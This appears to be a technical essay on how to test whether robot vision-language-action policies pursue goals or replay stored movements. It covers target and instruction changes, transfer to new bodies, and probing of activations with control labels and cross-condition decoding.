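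The equivalent test for the cup policy is to leave the cup where it is and start the arm from an unfamiliar pose. Longer training can replace one solution with another, as it did in the rats, so it makes sense to test the version of the policy that will be used. A failure needs cautious interpretation, because the lidocaine result suggests that a policy that repeats an old movement may still contain information about the goal that isn't controlling its behaviour.

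Passing this test shows only that a rat or a policy steers for a location, so the tester also has to move the object.

### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made the rats dislike one of the two kinds by following it with an injection that causes nausea. When the lever was returned, rats that had come to dislike the pellet they used to earn pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free one. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Pressing produced no pellets during this test, so the rats couldn't learn to press less by tasting what they earned. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellet. Adams (1982) found that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after they had come to dislike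 the pellet they used to earn.

A policy trained by imitation usually has no reward to devalue, but a user can change its instruction. The equivalent test keeps the scene as it was in training and asks for a different outcome, without giving the policy any demonstrations of the new request in that scene. Such demonstrations would let the policy learn the new behaviour directly, just as a rat could if it tasted the devalued pellet during the test.

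### What happens when the target moves

Many researchers compare VLAs on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that its test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and goals and only tiny differences in where things stand. A score above 90% is therefore compatible with almost any level on the scale from joint commands to outcomes. They built a harder version with five kinds of change:

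- the colour, texture or size of objects
- the position of objects
- the wording of the instruction, with its meaning preserved
- the task itself, such as a different target object or action
- the surroundings, such as background and lighting

Tests that change the position or the task are more informative, because only these changes make the old movement wrong. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, note that a policy can do well after changes of appearance or wording by replaying nearly the same actions.

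Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, running each task 50 times. All three had scored above 90% on the original tasks, but their scores nearly collapsed when the researchers moved objects or changed the task. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4 units. The paper doesn't define the unit, so these figures can be used to compare the policies but can't be converted to centimetres.

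Individual runs showed how the policies failed. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still went to the dressing's usual spot and closed on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm followed nearly the same path to the salad dressing as before. Of these results, the grasp at empty air is the best evidence of a stored movement. The soup result is more ambiguous, because a policy whose goal was to put some grocery item in the basket might also pick up the soup. The researchers presented these runs as illustrations and did not report how often each failure occurred.

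π0.5 did better than the others in places. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 0.38 on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, called Goal, after the objects moved, compared with zero for OpenVLA and π0. That is not the highest score for π0.5 under position changes. Wu and colleagues measured 29% on the same group, but 53% on the Spatial group, 19% on Object and 6% on the long tasks, an average of 26.8%. Their own policy averaged 39.3%. On changed tasks π0.5 averaged 24.8% and theirs 37.1%. With reworded instructions, π0.5 scored between 91% and 97%, which shows how flattering the less informative changes can be.

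Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. One was a change to the robot's starting pose, the closest robotic counterpart to the rats' new starting arm. Under that change, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and the best policy's was 50.3%. Because these rates count only completed tasks, they do not show whether the robots repeated their old paths or tried to reach the object and failed.

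The researchers also tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding irrelevant objects to the table made little difference to several policies, but moving the target sharply lowered success. The researchers concluded that the policies had learned where targets usually are rather than what they are. The policies were not replaying movements blindly, since success fell almost to zero when all the cameras were blacked out. A familiar scene may still trigger a stored movement, however, and a completely black image is so unlike the training data that it could disable any policy that uses vision.

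More recent policies perform much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives results from October 2026 for the policy ABot-M0, which completed 80% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without training on them, compared with 96.75% of the original tasks. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements relative to its current view instead of in fixed room coordinates. It scored 82.1% on changed layouts and 66.0% on changed starting poses. The layout score covers both added clutter and moved targets, so it may overstate how well the policy finds a target that has moved.

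### What happens when the instruction changes

A simple first check is to remove the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this on LIBERO in *When Vision Overrides Language*. OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, still completed 69.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% with instructions, and π0.5 completed 51.7%, compared with 96.9%. Without instructions, both completed only about 10% of the Goal tasks, which all use the same scene, so a policy can't tell from the images which task to do. In the other task groups, it often can. *LangForce* (2026) reports the same effect in training. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, a policy that never saw an instruction succeeded 44.6% of the time, and one trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time.

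A counterfactual instruction, which asks for a different task the robot could do in the same scene, is the closer equivalent of spoiling the reward. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the policies had always picked up alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the old task.

To measure this tendency, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 such tasks. π0.5 touched the object named in the new instruction in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. It completed the old task instead in 60.9%.

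The policies could often do what the new instruction asked once the object used in the old task was removed, so those failures don't mean that the instruction had no effect. Averaged over three policies, removing that object raised contact with the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20% to 40%. In a test on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in half its attempts with a cube it had not seen during its final training, and in four of its five failures it reverted to the task it had practised.

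Fang and colleagues also tried exaggerating the instruction's influence. They computed the action with the instruction, a(l), and without it, a(0), and executed

a = a(0) + ω[a(l) − a(0)].

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy, and a larger ω amplifies any difference the instruction makes. Using ω = 1.5 and a separately trained vision-only model for a(0) raised π0.5's rate of contact with the named object from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. Amplification helps only if the instruction already pushes the arm in the right direction, so in at least some trials the instruction was pushing it the right way but too weakly to overcome the habit associated with the scene.

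Success also depends on which part of the instruction changes. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new instructions for LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the instruction named a different object to move, but in none of 260 trials when the instruction named a different destination. Hou and Zhao conclude that the policy never redirects to a new destination. But they recorded only whether each trial succeeded, and a failure could mean either that the arm carried the bowl to its old destination or that it set off for the new one and dropped the bowl. This difference matters in the cup example, where the destination distinguishes representing an object from representing an outcome.

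Training can produce much better results. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scenes where several objects are equally easy to pick up and only the instruction identifies the right one. They then tested π0.5 in 100 new scenes with unfamiliar objects of familiar types, and it reached the named object in 74% of them. When they kept each scene the same but named a different object, it reached that one in 72%. One would expect this result if the instruction selects the target.

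The same policy reached for something in every scene when its instruction was blank, and in 99% of scenes when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. The instruction therefore influenced what the arm grasped but had little effect on whether it tried to grasp. A tester who only changed the instruction from one visible object to another would miss this.

Instructions can also specify how to do a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) describes tasks in which the robot must take a stated path around a transparent barrier or hold an object by a particular part. Current VLAs do not follow such instructions reliably, and this may not show up in ordinary success rates. Ignoring the stated path is weak evidence against a goal representation, because a policy could pursue the right outcome by another route. The barrier makes the test stricter because the robot can succeed only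 by taking the stated path.

### Scoring the approach separately from success

After the cup is moved, a policy may fumble the grasp at the new position or grasp neatly at the old one. Both count as failures in the success rate, although only the fumble is a motor problem.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, measured a policy's intention and execution separately in 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, unusual wording and clutter. They counted the intention as correct if the gripper came within a small radius of the right object at any moment. A version of π0 fine-tuned on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, had the right intention in 84.5% of trials, grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. Most of its failures therefore came after it had approached the right object. Success at grasping the same object also varied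 by up to 40% depending on where the robot was supposed to put it. The destination seems to have interfered with the grasp, which it should not have affected.

A policy can get a high intention score without understanding the request. The simplest scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a policy that habitually reaches for the obvious object would score well. A gripper that happens to move near the right object also counts. When the instruction described the object indirectly and the scene contained distractors, the score fell to 38.9%. In one such scene, the researchers asked for the rabbit's favourite vegetable with a toy bunny beside the carrot, and the fine-tuned π0 disturbed the wrong object much more often.

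Success is the product of two rates:

P(success) = P(approach) × P(success | approach).

The first rate depends mainly on which target the policy chooses, and the second mainly on its skill. The table breaks down four results this way. Small differences between rows mean little because the benchmarks define "approach" differently and lifting the object counts as success in InstructMove's figures.

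| Policy and test | Approaches the named object | Succeeds | Approaches that end in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, unfamiliar objects, wording and clutter | 84.5% | 30.4% | 36% |
| π0.5, new instruction in a training scene (LIBERO-CF) | 30.8% | 13.2% | 43% |
| π0.5, named object swapped in a new scene (InstructMove) | 72% | 53% | 74% |
| GR00T N1.7, ordinary instruction in a new scene (InstructMove) | 76% | 17% | 22% |

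In the LIBERO-CF row, π0.5 completes the task slightly more often after approaching the right object than π0 does in the row above. Its overall success rate is lower because it seldom approaches the right object. GR00T N1.7 usually finds the right object but succeeds in only 17% of trials, so its grasp needs improvement. A developer who saw only the success rate might try to improve its language understanding instead.

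Approach rates need a correction for chance. *RoboSPA* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of objects and p is the task success rate. Perfect selection gives 1 and random choice gives 0. But a policy that picks the right object and then drops it gets a lower selection score, which using the approach rate for p avoids. In InstructMove's scenes with six objects, π0.5's approach rate of 74% becomes 0.69. In scenes with two objects of the same kind, where the instruction identifies the target by its position relative to something else, its rate of 46% becomes −0.08. Guessing between the two objects would produce about the same rate, so the 46% isn't evidence that the policy partly understands "left of".

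A tester should also record where the arm goes when it does not approach the right object. Approaching the old target, approaching an unrelated object and closing on an empty spot suggest different faults. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scored committed approaches separately from success and found that four policies headed for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials after the instruction named another one.

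### How far the results reach

Most of the policies with the worst results had just been fine-tuned, meaning trained for a final round on a small set of demonstrations, and each LIBERO scene in that set usually came with one task. The results therefore apply to policies trained this way, not to robot policies in general. π0.5 approached the named object in 31% of trials after such training and in 72% after training on scenes where it needed the instruction. These figures come from two benchmarks that also differ in other ways, but training with more than one instruction per scene has helped in direct comparisons too. *CAST* (2025) describes policies trained on extra instructions for things the robot could have done in the recorded scenes. In navigation, such a policy did 27% better than an otherwise identical one trained without the extra instructions. When distractors made several actions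 plausible, such as putting something in a pot or on a cloth, the extra instructions doubled the success rate.

Such improvements make a pass harder to interpret, because a policy can also pass by storing more movements. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on one of their new tasks and raised its success from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original, it succeeded in only 28% of trials on the new tasks, and adding the rest of the original tasks reduced that to 4%. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied runs and raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%, but its score with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. A policy that had learned to aim for the object wherever the robot started should have gained more with changed starting poses, unless it lacked the skill to move from them.

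Testers can detect a larger set of stored movements by placing the target between and beyond the training positions and recording where the misses land. If the policy has a stored movement for each training position, its misses should cluster at the training position nearest the target. If it is aiming at the target but lacks skill, its misses should scatter around the target.

The tester can also ask for new combinations of learned tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested a policy that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. This suggests that the policy had learned two separate routines. However, it may also have failed because errors had more time to build up in the longer task, or because no demonstration contained a scene with the bowl already on the stove.

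The most useful combination is a new instruction and a new layout in the same trial. If only the instruction changes, a policy can pass by storing one path per instruction. It can pass a test that only moves the target by always pursuing that same target. LIBERO-PRO omits the combined case because it does not pair task changes with its other changes. InstructMove includes it by swapping the named object in test scenes that have new layouts. π0.5's 72% is therefore much harder to explain by stored paths than a similar score in a familiar scene.

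## Testing the same goal with a different body

Tests that move the target or change the instruction use the same robot, so a policy can pass them with joint commands that suit only one arm. Giving the policy a longer arm or a different gripper shows whether it has learned anything less tied to the body. The experiments with reverse pliers and the comparisons of hand and foot did the same for brains.

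The new body must be physically able to do the task, which a person can check by steering it through the task by remote control. The tester then keeps the request the same, moves the target so that an old path would miss it, and records the robot's choice of object and early direction separately from its success. Running the old body in the same scenes shows how much of any drop comes from the scenes. What a pass means depends on what the policy already knew about the new body, and researchers have used three designs:

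- The policy controls a body that appears nowhere in its training data. Success can't come from practice with that body, but a failure may only reflect an unfamiliar camera view or clumsy control.
- The training data include both bodies, but only one of them demonstrates the new task. Since the policy can already control the other body, the test shows more directly whether the content of the task carries over.
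- The researcher records the policy's activations with both bodies and compares them. This can reveal what the two cases have in common, but not whether the policy acts on it.

### Learning a task from human video

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate the new task instead of robots. They filmed 14 hours of household tasks with cameras on the person's head and wrists, tracked the hands, and labelled each short step in words. They then fine-tuned the robot policy π0.5 on an equal mix of this video and robot demonstrations of the most similar task in their robot data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on the robot demonstrations alone. Each test included something shown only in the human videos.

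| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting bottles on a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Which carton each colour goes into | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is a score for items placed correctly, and the last is sorting accuracy. Each figure comes from only 20 to 40 runs, so the standard error of the dresser difference is between 10 and 15 points. This makes the dresser gain much less certain than the spice rack gain.

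The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of π0.5 that had less varied pretraining (earlier training on robot data). Human video didn't help with no robot pretraining or with a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. It clearly helped at three quarters, and helped more when pretraining also included many other kinds of robot. As variety increased, human and robot data also went from separate to overlapping clusters in plots of the network's activations. Kareer and colleagues conclude that varied pretraining produces representations that don't depend on the body, and that these make the transfer possible. Both trends fit that account, but more pretraining could also have caused each separately.

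### Why egg sorting is the most telling case

For the spice rack and the dresser, the human videos showed the room in which the robot would work, so the policy could have improved by becoming familiar with the room, without learning a new goal. The egg task is different because the robot data already covered picking up eggs and putting them in cartons, but not the rule that white eggs go in the left carton and brown eggs in the right one. The policy trained without human video scored 57%, close to the 50% expected from random placement, and more varied pretraining did little to help it, so the rule must have come from the videos.

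Two details of the method strengthen this case. In the spice and dresser tasks, the policy first writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and then produces movements to match. Kareer and colleagues left out the writing stage when they tested egg sorting and table clearing, so the choice of carton could not have come from a newly written instruction. The human data also contained no gripper commands, because it is hard to estimate from video how far a hand has closed. The robot therefore learned how to grip an egg from robot data and where to take it from the human videos.

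The policy trained with human video placed about four more of the twelve eggs correctly. If sorting accuracy counts only the eggs placed, its rise from 57% to 78% explains at most two and a half of those, so the policy must also have placed more eggs overall.

The result also does not show that the policy represents the sorted cartons as an outcome. The policy could store one path to the left and one to the right, and select between them based on the egg's colour. A tester could tell which is true by putting both cartons on the same side of the bowl, so that one of the old paths would end on bare table.

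### Policies on arms they have never controlled

Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, trained the vision-language part of a policy to describe each short stretch of movement in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", while an action expert learned to produce the movement. They then ran the policy, without further training, on three robots that were not in its training data. One was a familiar type of arm with a new gripper and camera position, and the other two were different arms. The policy succeeded in over 50% of trials on average, about twice the rate of the best comparison policy. Publicly available models scored about zero, including a version of π0.5 that had done well on the robot it was tuned for.

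The comparison policies used the same architecture, data and form of output, and differed only in what the vision-language part learned to predict, so the results show that describing movement in words helped. Zha and colleagues suggest that such descriptions stay close to what the model had already learned from text and images, and so preserve its ability to recognise objects and scenes. However, "move forward 5 cm" describes what the hand does and leaves out the purpose of the movement. The experiment is good evidence for a representation that carries over to a different arm, but it could still represent movement rather than a goal.

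*Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a policy trained on ten simulated tasks with five robot arms. It succeeded in about 93% of trials, both with those arms and with four new ones. Its internal summaries of what the robot was doing clustered more by task than by robot. The researchers had trained the network to produce this clustering, which looks like a code for goals. One of their training objectives, a contrastive loss, pulled together the summaries of runs of the same task and pushed apart those of different tasks. When they removed this loss, success fell only to 90.6% on the familiar arms and 91.4% on the new ones, so the policy evidently needed little of the separation that the loss had encouraged.

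The policy also received the goal's position as an input at every step, so it never had to infer the goal. The new arms added little difficulty. The simulator pulled the hand towards each commanded position, so the arms differed mainly in how closely they followed. An ordinary imitation policy scored 82.7% on familiar arms and 81.8% on new ones, which suggests that this change of body is a weak test of what any policy represents.

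Other groups have confirmed few of these results. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer and found no independent replication that met their definition. Only 15 of the papers both isolated what was transferred and reported how much the results varied.

### What overlapping activations can show

The plots in all three studies use t-SNE, which draws each list of activations as a dot on a plane and tends to keep neighbours together. The picture changes with the method's settings, and the distances between clusters are unreliable. Two groups that overlap on the plane may be easy to separate in the original data, which has hundreds of dimensions.

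Even real overlap would be ambiguous, because a network that ignored its input would produce identical activations for humans and robots. A network that represents goals must produce similar activations when different bodies pursue the same goal, and distinct activations for different goals. *IGRD* (2026) comes closer to showing this, using 200 video clips of people or robots grasping or releasing something. Grasping and releasing formed separate groups, while human and robot examples of the same action moved closer together. But the two actions also require opposite hand movements, so the grouping could reflect movement rather than goals.

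Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, replaced the picture with a number. They divided the distance between the average human and average robot activations by the spread within each group:

R = distance between averages / spread within groups.

As Yuan and colleagues added human video, R fell for a VLA but did not fall consistently for a second policy, which predicts future video as well as actions. Between the smallest and largest amounts of human video, success on simulated kitchen tasks rose for both policies, from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the video-predicting policy. Transfer therefore doesn't require this kind of overlap. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the VLA's activations converged because it only had to produce actions in a form shared by both bodies.

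Making a policy treat two bodies alike can reduce transfer. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained policies on robot demonstrations and 532 videos of people cooking. A policy with separate components for encoding and producing human and robot actions succeeded in 41.5% of trials, compared with 17.5% for one that shared those components and 12.0% for one trained without the videos. People and robots may need different movements in the same scene, so even a policy that represents the same goal for both would have to process the two bodies differently somewhere in the network. A tester should therefore expect both bodies to share a goal representation in part of the network, and should not treat differences elsewhere as evidence against one.

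### How a path or a sentence can carry over instead

Like OpenVLA, most of these policies output a displacement of the hand, Δx, and leave the joint angles q to a controller. For robot e, with its hand at position x,

next q = Kₑ(x + Δx),

where Kₑ is the conversion for that robot's joints. Only Kₑ depends on the arm. A policy that has memorised a series of displacements can therefore trace the same path with any arm that can reach it. Kareer and colleagues put human movements into a similar form, using the palm and two fingers to define the position and orientation of the hand. A person's path from bowl to carton is then also a path for the robot.

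The comparison policies in *LAP* show that a shared output format does not guarantee transfer, but when a path does transfer, the shared format may still be the reason. That possibility is less of a problem once the hand touches something. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same displacement can have different physical effects on two robots, and that a hand with a different number of fingers may need another grasp. Changing the gripper is therefore a harder test than changing the arm alone.

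Some evidence suggests that much of what transfers between bodies is the path of the hand. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, trained policies to predict, along with their actions, either a box around the relevant object, a description of the next movement, or a trace of the hand's future path. All three improved transfer to new simulated robots, each with 50 demonstrations per task, but the path helped most and the box least. Yuan and colleagues found that more human video improved predictions of where the wrist would travel but didn't consistently improve predictions for the fingers, perhaps partly because finger positions are hard to label accurately. Neither result shows that the policies memorised paths, since a policy can fit a new path to each scene. To find out whether they did, a tester has to change the body and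 move the target in the same trial.

A policy can also get the goal from written step descriptions. When Kareer and colleagues used human data to train only the stage that writes steps, the arm carried out some steps incorrectly. Told to pick up a spice bottle, it took one that was already on the tray. When they used the data only for the movement stage, the policy kept writing "pick up spice bottle" long after it had picked one up. The spice and dresser results therefore depended partly on learning which sentence to write. Even the egg policy was trained with step descriptions, which could have taught it to treat the two colours differently. A control would give every egg the same description, "put the egg in the carton", so that only the video showed the rule.

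### Three controls

**Joint-level actions.** If the policy has to output joint angles, it can't rely on the controller to convert a path into them. Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026) ran this control in simulation in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*. They used demonstrations of three tasks from each of two robots, then tested each robot on the other's tasks. A policy that output joint positions succeeded in 24% of trials and one that output hand displacements in 26%, so the shared hand coordinates made little difference. Similarities between the tasks may explain some of that success, since one robot had practised clicking a bell and the other an alarm clock. Testing a policy trained without the other robot's demonstrations would show how much these similarities contributed.

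Their best policy reached 61.3%. It predicted a compressed code for the change between two camera images, and a separate decoder for each robot turned the code into joint positions. The code could still represent a path rather than a goal, because the researchers had trained it to be similar whenever the hands moved similarly. The same caution applies to *CIALLO*, in which Choo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call their shared code "intent". They train it to reconstruct the robot's next short sequence of actions, so it has to preserve the movement.

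A gripper with its open and close commands swapped would be the closest equivalent of the reverse pliers. The tester trains a probe on the normal gripper to distinguish an upcoming grasp from an upcoming release, then applies it to the swapped one. If the probe reads a code for taking hold, it should remain accurate. If it reads a code for the command, it should be wrong far more often than chance, because each command now has the opposite effect.

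Reversing the commands of a finished policy would make it fail whether it represents goals or motor patterns, because it would have no information about the change beforehand. The monkeys had practised with their pliers. The policy could likewise practise with the reversed gripper on other tasks, such as picking up blocks, with an input that identifies the gripper. It could then attempt the cup task, which it had learned only with the normal gripper. The tester should record activations before the jaws move, because closing jaws look the same to the camera with either gripper. A further check is to use a hollow object, which the robot can hold by spreading the jaws inside the rim. This reverses the command and also looks different to the camera.

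Nobody appears to have published this test. *Gripper-aware Vision Language Action Models* (2026) measures how much a policy's actions change when only the identity of the gripper changes. This shows whether the policy adapts its movements, but not whether it keeps the same goal. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports reversing the gripper command by editing activations, which changes the command u itself. The proposed test instead changes the effect that a given u has.

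To patch between bodies, the tester records activations while one robot takes a cup to the tray, then copies them into a run in which another robot, under the same policy, is taking a cup to the sink. If the activations carry the goal, the second robot should turn towards the tray with movements that suit its own arm. As in any patching test for goals, the tray should be in a different place in each run. *ManipScope* (2026) uses a suitable score, which measures whether the policy's commands shift from the patched run's original target towards the target of the run that supplied the activations. An arbitrary disturbance would change the movement but not necessarily raise this score.

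No one seems to have run this control on a policy either, although Grant and colleagues, among others, have copied activations between tasks. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (2026) comes closest. It trains a model to treat human and robot actions as interchangeable when they have the same effect. Adding this objective raised the model's score for matching effects from 46.8% to 81.4%. But the model predicts the results of actions and was trained to match them across bodies, so the score can't show whether a policy trained only to imitate would learn to represent a goal the same way for two bodies.

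## Reading a goal out of a policy's activations

A policy that reaches for the wrong object may have lost the request, or may still represent it without acting on it, and its behaviour doesn't show which. Packard and McGaugh could find out which was true of their rats only by silencing part of the brain, after which the rats went to the right place again. A tester with access to a network's activations can look for the goal by training a probe to predict it from them.

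The procedure runs in this order:

1. Choose a goal variable and a movement variable.
2. Collect runs in which they vary independently.
3. Train a probe to predict the goal from the activations.
4. Do the same from the policy's raw input, for comparison.
5. Repeat the training with control labels, which carry no information about the goal.
6. Test the goal probe on locations, scenes and effectors absent from its training data.

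### Choosing the variables and recording the runs

In the cup example, the goal variable could be the cup's destination (tray or sink), and the movement variable could be the direction the arm carries it (left or right). To separate the two, the tester swaps the tray and the sink in half the runs and requests each destination equally often in both layouts, so that knowing the destination doesn't help predict the direction.

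This balance holds only if the policy follows the instructions. A policy that has stored only one path, leading left, will carry the cup left under both instructions. The tester should label each run with both the requested destination and the one the arm heads for. Runs where the two differ show which one the probe predicts.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) probes π0.5 and saves the activations of every layer at each time step. For the cup policy, the most useful recordings are again those from before the arm starts carrying the cup.

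### What a probe could learn without the policy's help

The instruction contains the word "tray", so a probe on the text alone can predict the destination perfectly. Finding the destination in the activations then shows only that the network has retained a word from its input. Comparing the result with a probe on the raw input reveals this problem. For images, a linear probe on pixels is a weak baseline because it performs poorly on almost any task. Probing an untrained copy of the policy or a separate vision network gives a fairer comparison.

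Choosing a variable that no single input determines also helps. The instruction doesn't give the tray's location, and the image doesn't show whether the user wants the tray or the sink, so a probe for the position of the requested object can succeed only if something has combined the two. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses a variable of this kind for world-action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. Its probe classifies each patch of the camera image by whether it belongs to the object named in the instruction. The score is the average of the share of target patches and the share of other patches that the probe classifies correctly, so a probe that rejects every patch gets 50%.

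*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* decodes the direction from the gripper to the target and compares the error with two baselines. Always predicting the average direction in the training data gives an error of 33.1 degrees. Predicting the average for each scene gives 19.0 degrees, so a probe must have an error below 19.0 to show that it does more than recognise the scene. However, the direction to the target is close to the direction of movement, so a probe could succeed by decoding movement. Starting the arm from different poses weakens this correlation, because the same tray is then to the left in some runs and to the right in others.

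### Control labels

A flexible probe can also learn a rule of its own that says little about how the network organises its information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in ELMo, a language model. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the model's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The network has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined

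selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the large nonlinear one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging probe accuracy.

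A probe on a robot policy is more likely to memorise scenes or moments than words, so control labels should be assigned by scene or moment. Giving each scene a single random label shows how well the probe recognises scenes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all states at the same position in a language model's reasoning the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. For a robot, the equivalent is one random label per time step. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps labels between whole trajectories, which preserves the labels' order in time but breaks their link with the activations.

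### When the probe recognises the episode

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for signs of impending failure in OpenVLA's activations. They ran the frozen policy 20 times on each of five simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

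On failed runs with the rectangle, the best probe scored 0.972, where guessing would score 0.5. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random step from just before a failure above a random earlier step. But these runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed as the runs the probe was trained on. Mahato and Ren therefore treat the score as evidence only that the probe can separate the steps in retrospect, not that it can predict failure in a new episode. They point out that the probe might be relying on a familiar starting state, the visual disturbance, or adjacent frames.

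Adjacent frames are nearly identical, so if one is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the probe can succeed by memorizing stretches of video. Keeping all of a run's frames in the same split is not enough when another run starts from the same state and repeats much of the episode, so the tester has to hold out whole starting states or scenes.

The probe did considerably worse, scoring 0.689, when it was tested without retraining on failed runs with a shifted camera image instead of the rectangle. On undisturbed runs it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode, even though Mahato and Ren had set its threshold on those same runs. The score of 0.689 is still above chance, so the probe had learned more than to detect a black rectangle. But it may have partly learned to track the time elapsed in a run, since steps just before a failure tend to come late. Testing a probe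 given only the step number would show how well timing alone predicts failure.

A goal probe can fail in the same way. Many robot datasets pair each scene with one task, so a probe can predict the destination from activations that encode the scene, such as a kitchen, even if they don't encode a goal.

### The cross-condition score

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned cross-condition decoding, the last step of the procedure, into a score. Ordinary decoding uses the same conditions for training and testing. Their cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is instead the average accuracy on conditions left out of training:

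CCGP = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_K) / K,

where each A is the decoder's accuracy on the conditions left out, and K is the number of ways to choose which conditions to leave out.

Suppose the cup policy has two activations of interest, plus a little noise. In layout 1 the tray is on the left and the sink is on the right, and in layout 2 they are swapped. The table shows three ways the policy might encode what it is doing.

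| What the activations encode | Tray, layout 1 | Sink, layout 1 | Tray, layout 2 | Sink, layout 2 | Ordinary accuracy | CCGP across layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | about 100% | about 100% |
| Destination, separately for each layout | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | about 100% | about 50% |
| Direction of movement | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | about 50% | about 0% |

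If the policy uses a separate code for each layout, a linear probe trained on all four conditions can add the two activations. The sum is 1 for the tray and −1 for the sink in both layouts, so ordinary decoding is nearly perfect. A probe trained only on layout 1 relies on the first activation, which is zero apart from noise in layout 2, so its accuracy there is at chance. Training on layout 2 and testing on layout 1 fails in the same way, and the average accuracy of the two tests is 50%.

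A policy with one stored path for each combination of layout and instruction could produce this pattern. So could a policy that represents the destination in a different format in each layout, so a score at chance can't distinguish between the two. A score near zero is more informative. In that case, the probe has learned that a positive value means "tray", but the value actually means "left", so every answer is wrong once the tray moves to the right. If the tester had collected runs only in layout 1, the code for movement would have looked like a perfect code for the destination.

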